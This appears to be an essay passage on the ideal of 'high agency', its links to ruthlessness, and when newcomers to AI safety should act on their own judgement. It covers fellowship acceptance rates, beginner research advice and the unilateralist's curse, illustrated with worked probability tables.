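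The usual definition of agency doesn't require anyone to lead. A person who looks for the most useful project around, offers to help, and objects when the leader goes wrong is choosing a goal deliberately and acting on it. One of Dixon-Luinenburg's friends made a similar point about Samwise, who stands up to Frodo and makes sure the mission succeeds. So her complaint is a stronger objection to the admiration of heroes than to agency itself. But newcomers hear about both from the same people and may not separate them.

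In a later EA Forum discussion, one member also made a practical case for having fewer heroes. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01%, 99% of it is left. The member thought that heroic responsibility leads people to undervalue management and maintenance, and to leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs will solve everything. Someone else replied that they had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job for that reason, and neither gave an example.

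### Agency and bad character

The most serious charge is that the ideal attracts ruthless people, or gives ordinary people an excuse to behave ruthlessly. Satell (2026), in *Silicon Valley Pundits Are Obsessed With The Concept Of "High Agency"*, quotes a definition by Eric Weinstein, who popularised the term. Weinstein's high-agency person, when told that something is impossible, starts thinking about how to get around whoever said so. This habit is useful when an official has misread the rules, but bad when the other person has the right to refuse.

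One blogger who had been proud of being agentic gives an example from a live role-playing game. The blogger's character needed a gun, other players had guns, and within 40 minutes half the characters were dead, which wasn't much fun for the people playing them. In a more worrying example, a friend of the blogger realised that part of his mind was still working out how to get a woman to kiss him after she had made clear that she didn't want to. The blogger thinks this happens because some people are much better at finding ways to reach a goal than at knowing what they really want or noticing how their methods affect others.

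In *All the Worst People Seem to Want to Be 'High Agency'*, a guest essay in the *New York Times*, Haigney (2026) also objects to praising agency without asking what it is for. She likes the version one of her students described, sewing a button back on your own shirt. In an interview titled *Agency, Agency, Agency*, she said that "Dictators are quite high agency". She also calls the ideal "an ethos for a gambler's time" (quoted in the newsletter Hater's Guide to Living Well), because she thinks people now overvalue taking risks.

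Haigney notes that a low-agency person is what video games call a nonplayer character, or NPC, a background figure that no human controls. People use "NPC" as an insult. An earlier version of the idea appeared on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky once advised readers who knew they were NPCs to give money to people starting ambitious projects. Hall finds the term "morally repugnant" because it implies that some people don't count. Her interviewer, Clara Collier, said that the more time she spent among people who prize ambition, the more often she met this dehumanising view of others. This view makes the problem of crowded inboxes worse, because someone who regards other people as background characters won't worry much about using up their time.

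In *Agency is for sociopaths*, her reply to the *Times* essay, Hall (2026) argues that ruthless people look agentic because they never learned the social scripts that hold everyone else back. She compares agency to physical strength, which bad people also have but nobody thinks good people should avoid. She argues that ruthless people don't need encouragement and won't be changed by any book, while conscientious people hang back and can be influenced. A reader of the reply added that people tend to call founders "agentic" when their work isn't obviously good for anyone, and to use other words for founders who have clearly done some good.

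More recently, Hall has come to doubt that agency and bad character are linked at all. In the interview with Greenberg, she said the apparent link may be an example of Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated traits seem related because we only look at a selected group. Suppose that half of all people are agentic, half have strong, loyal friendships, and neither trait affects the other. Out of 100 people, 25 have both traits, 25 are only agentic, 25 only have loyal friends and 25 have neither. If either trait is enough for success, 75 of them succeed. Among those 75, only half of the agentic people have loyal friends, compared with all of the people who aren't agentic, so agentic people seem less likely to have loyal friends even though the traits are unrelated in the whole population.

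This may well be part of the explanation, and better data would help settle it. Psychologists have studied the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and some have linked dark traits to higher incomes. But according to Science's *Does a 'dark triad' of personality traits make you more successful?*, critics consider much of that research superficial and statistically weak, and income isn't a measure of agency. The paradox is also less reassuring than it looks, because people learn what agency is from successful examples, and in the invented numbers half of those examples have no loyal friends, even though agency didn't cause this.

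Cottrell is a harder case for Hall's argument about conscientious people. She was afraid of seeming entitled, like the people Hall wants to reach, and the encouragement helped her but then led her to ignore warnings she should have listened to. Hall has described something similar in herself, though she blames utilitarianism. She told Greenberg that in her thirties she came to see her time as worth more than other people's because she was going to be useful, and that this made her a worse person. Both had good intentions but gave too little weight to other people's interests.

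The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the sympathetic review of Hall's book, also doubts that good intentions are enough. He agrees with much of her advice, but reading it reminded him how badly high agency can turn out. Hall describes her three years of drug addiction as the opposite of agency, whereas Caplan regards them as a choice. Many people would reject his view of addiction, but he doesn't need it for his general point that someone readier to act on unusual ideas will also act on more bad ones. He would trust only people very low in neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and distress, with maximum agency, which excludes many of the anxious people whom advocates most want to encourage.

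Satell also says that Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud, fits the definition of high agency as well as Elon Musk does. He suggests that the difference between them may be luck, and borrows a thought experiment from Warren Buffett to explain. If a million monkeys bet on coin flips, about one will win twenty times in a row and look like a genius until it loses.

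A single fraud can show that agency and a stated wish to do good don't guarantee decent behaviour, but it can't show that agency caused the fraud or how often agentic people behave badly. In early 2023, an EA Forum member associated with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote about what they had learned from FTX's collapse. They had become more concerned about people who act ambitiously on a narrow view of their own and break important norms along the way, and thought the movement should assume that more than 1% of the people it attracts are dangerous. But they weren't sure that the typical member should become more moderate. Before the collapse, FTX's apparent success had made them more favourable to moving fast and breaking things. They dropped that view afterwards and said it had probably been a mistake to base it on one company.

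## When people new to AI safety should act on their own judgement

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People new to it often have to decide how much to do before anyone experienced has agreed to supervise them. They might email a researcher, run a small experiment, publish early results, found an organisation, or take an idea to officials or journalists. A clumsy email wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but a legislator's staff can come away from a bad meeting less willing to see anyone else who works on AI safety. General advice to be more or less agentic will be wrong for some of these choices.

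### More applicants than places

Starting under a mentor would be safest, but the usual programmes turn down most applicants. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with established researchers, made offers to 126 of the 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Its policy and strategy track made offers to 17 of 445 applicants (3.8%). Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, accepts around 3% of applicants.

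Competition for places has grown quickly. Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, said in the discussion of his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. SPAR, a part-time programme open to undergraduates, is larger, with more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

Pivotal thinks that applying is usually still worth it. Its main form takes most people less than an hour, and the section for each mentor takes 15 to 30 minutes. At 90 minutes per application and a 3% acceptance rate, applicants together spend about 50 hours on forms for every place. That is modest for nine weeks of mentoring, but the 97% who are rejected still have to find something else to do.

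*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review of rejection letters from about 20 organisations, found that almost all the letters tell people to reapply and many recommend publishing some work. Nobody knows how much people lose by missing out on a programme. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Many alumni get good jobs, but the programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

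### Small projects and early results

Neel Nanda, who chose research internships over a fourth year at university, now runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies mechanistic interpretability, or what happens inside AI models. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics and then do throwaway projects of one to five days each, even if they have no mentor. They should spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. After a few weeks of this, they can move on to sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising.

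This arrangement suits people with poor judgement, which Nanda expects beginners to have. He warns that they often become convinced that a research direction is good well before they can recognise a bad one. He doesn't mind this in a small project, because chasing a hopeless idea once or twice is a good lesson and the beginner loses only a few days.

Other beginners have the opposite problem. When a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda replied that people often obsess over finding the best thing to do and forget that they need to do something. One reader said that every time they settled on a plan, they found another article recommending a different one, and that they learned less than they would have by trying something. Nanda does ask people to check for earlier work once their projects become more serious, and thinks AI literature searches have removed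 most of the excuses not to.

He also encourages beginners to publish, because public work is their best credential, and he values a careful negative result over a shaky positive one. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is more hesitant, because in a young field any paper may be somebody's introduction to the subject, and mediocre work can put off promising people. This matters little for a beginner's blog post, which few people will read. Sharing sensitive information is a bigger worry, because newcomers often can't tell what is sensitive. A beginner who finds a new way to make a model help with an attack should first show it privately to a few experienced people, because they can't take it back once they post it.

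Emailing a researcher carries little risk, though it takes the researcher's time. Nanda answers every request for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to his MATS group. He suggests writing to a paper's first author instead of the famous last author, asking for a chat or feedback, and linking to work that builds on theirs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that senders should assume the reader is busy and may stop reading at any point.

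### The unilateralist's curse

Other mistakes last longer and mainly harm other people. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning people will make too many of them. Suppose several people could each launch a project alone, and each will do so if they think it would benefit everyone. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a farmer, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

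If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a harmful project as good, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them launches it.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general model. Let V be the project's true value. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If V is negative, the chances of a mistake are:

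- For any one person: p = 1 − F(−V)
- For at least one of the N people: P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and several people estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the action to be beneficial. With only four people, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 50%.

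People can correct for this without talking to each other, by setting a higher bar for launching a project than they would if no one else could launch it. If the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the only person who could launch a project should act on any estimate above 0. If two people could launch it, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only on one above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is therefore right that the curse doesn't afflict everyone who can act alone. But the correction requires a rough idea of how many others could act, which a newcomer seldom has.

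Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite error. If 20 reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, independently of one another, and all of them must agree, the project has only a 12% chance of passing. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and mention the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

A newcomer can avoid both errors by asking a few people. In the table below, anyone who wants to launch a project first asks two people from outside the group of 20. These advisers err independently and at the same rates as everyone else, 5% for harmful projects and 10% for good ones. The figures for the good project apply when the person proposing it has judged it correctly.

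| Rule | Chance that someone launches the harmful project | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 64% | 100% |
| Ask two people and stop if both object | 9% | 99% |
| Ask two people and stop if either objects | 0.25% | 81% |
| Get all 20 reviewers to agree | Almost 0% | 12% |

If advisers' mistakes were independent, talking to two of them would remove most of the danger and stop very few good projects. Real advisers will help less, because they often share blind spots. Friends who have read the same essays as the newcomer will tend to miss the same problems.

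The advisers' reasons for objecting also matter. 80,000 Hours says a newcomer has little reason to drop a project just because people who haven't thought much about it expect it to achieve little. But if a significant minority of informed people think it would do serious harm, the newcomer shouldn't go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own advice. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents about the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it isn't clear whether more conformity would have made history go better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them, but an unclear record doesn't show that acting alone was mostly good. Bostrom and colleagues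 reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars were perhaps so deferential for other reasons that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. If newcomers to AI safety are just as deferential, they also need some encouragement to act alone.

### Are newcomers too deferential?

One post on the EA Forum argues that people new to AI safety shouldn't assume someone more qualified will act. It adapts the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment about a passer-by who could save a child from drowning in a shallow pond by ruining a pair of shoes. In the new version there are lifeguards at the pond, but they don't move, even when the passer-by screams at them. The post compares the passer-by to Alice, a college student whose advisers ask whether she has considered founding an organisation, or trying to work out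 from first principles how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alice replies that there must be people far more qualified. Her advisers don't mind if she rejects these ideas, but they want her to consider them seriously first.

In a joint reply, two members agreed that the typical effective altruist is too deferential, but said that the lifeguards may be standing still because the water is full of alligators. They argued that newcomers often propose things that experienced people have already rejected as dangerous, and will ignore the warning if they have come to believe that those people are useless. The two members therefore advised people to find out why nobody has acted.

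Someone else pointed out that a bad idea is often harmless. A poor research direction probably won't hurt anyone, but some attempts to coordinate a community use up a shared resource and get in the way of other attempts. Another reader wondered why the post didn't suggest training as a lifeguard, since people who can barely swim would save more children if they trained first.

The urgent tone also worried some readers. One found heroic responsibility beautiful but had seen people burn out on promising projects, and wanted the post to show more concern for readers' wellbeing. Another objected that the post relied on an unusually dire view of the AI problem. Even someone who accepts that view can usually spare a day or two to ask why nobody has acted, and the most common answer may be lack of time.

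Newcomers can also defer without noticing. Hall made her remark that AI safety has scripts which look radical only from outside in an *Asterisk* interview with Clara Collier. Collier said that effective altruism teaches people they may not be the best judges of what they should do, so it attracts people who "really just want to be told what to do". Hall agreed, saying that many people in the movement fear they are morally bad and want somebody to tell them how to be good. She said that she was like this herself for a long time, and that it makes people very susceptible to groupthink.

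These are two people's impressions. More than 2,000 people applied for the same fellowship, which fits those impressions, but a funded place with a good mentor would attract plenty of independent thinkers too. If Hall and Collier are right, 20 newcomers following one script don't provide 20 independent judgements. Few of them will do anything harmful when the script is right, but when it is wrong they will all make the same mistake and won't discover it by asking each other.

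For this reason it helps to form an opinion before asking for other people's. 80,000 Hours distinguishes a person's "impressions", meaning what seems best to them, from their "all-considered view", which takes account of what others think. It recommends developing one's own impressions but basing high-stakes actions on the all-considered view. Bostrom and colleagues use the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" for a similar policy.

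People have more room to act on their own impressions when choosing a career, because their mistakes mostly harm themselves. On the podcast 80k After Hours, Alex Lawsen discussed common career mistakes, including taking 80,000 Hours' own rankings too seriously and feeling a need to work directly on AI right away.

### Founders, officials and journalists

An organisation is harder to undo than a blog post, because it takes on staff, money and other people's trust. Kidd thinks the AI safety field drives founders away by giving them too little status compared with researchers. According to Kidd, applications to the MATS fellowship grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of researchers in the field grows only 1.25-fold. Kidd argues that new organisations could take on more of the applicants, but acknowledges a conflict of interest as the founder of an AI safety organisation.

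Nanda replied that he generally recommends founding an organisation only after some experience in the field. Founders must constantly make hard judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign of whether they were wrong. He struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and that advocacy and training programmes don't require research skills.

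Neither had systematic evidence, but another commenter gave an example that supports Nanda's worry about feedback. This person had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with workshops that recruited people into AI safety. The clearest effect they had on any participant was that someone quit an unrelated job and went to OpenAI to make AI more capable. That would have counted as a success if the workshops were judged by how many participants went to work on AI.

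MATS added a founding and field-building track for its autumn 2026 cohort. The track gives some would-be founders a mentor to question their plans, which is a sensible compromise between Kidd's and Nanda's views. 80,000 Hours generally recommends spending one to three years in an area before leading an independent or high-stakes project.

80,000 Hours considers AI policy perhaps the riskiest field it recommends, because success is hard to measure and much of the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. It also learned that publicity can leave a lasting impression. In its early days it promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still believe it is the organisation's top recommendation, although the organisation has said several times that it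 isn't.

Newcomers who want to influence policy can start by replying to a public consultation, which the review of rejection letters lists among the things anyone can do this week. Officials have asked for these comments and expect some to be poor.

### Two projects compared

Suppose a newcomer is choosing between two projects. One is spending five days testing whether a published interpretability finding also holds for a different AI model. The other is emailing a legislator's office a proposal for an AI bill without talking to the groups already working on that bill. The figures below are invented and show each project's effect on other people in the field, measured in hours of their work.

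| | Research project | Proposal sent without asking anyone | Proposal sent after a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it helps | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hours gained if it helps | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that it does harm | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Hours lost if it does harm | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Hours others spend on the call | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average effect in hours | +8 | −10 | +5 |

If the research project produces a mistaken result, other people may rely on it until the newcomer corrects it. The proposal could make the office lose patience with everyone working on the subject, and the established groups would then have to win back its trust.

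The research project is worthwhile unless its chance of harm is above 50%, so the newcomer can badly misjudge that chance without much consequence. But the proposal does more harm than good once its chance of harm is above 2.5%. Someone who guesses 1% when the truth is 5% will expect to save others 6 hours and will send the email. If 20 newcomers have the same idea, the ones who guessed lowest will email the office.

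The newcomer can get a better estimate from an hour's call with one of the established groups. People there know the office, and they may have tried the same idea last year and know why it failed. The newcomer can still send the proposal if they only find it dull, but should drop it and spend the week on the research project if they think it would do harm.
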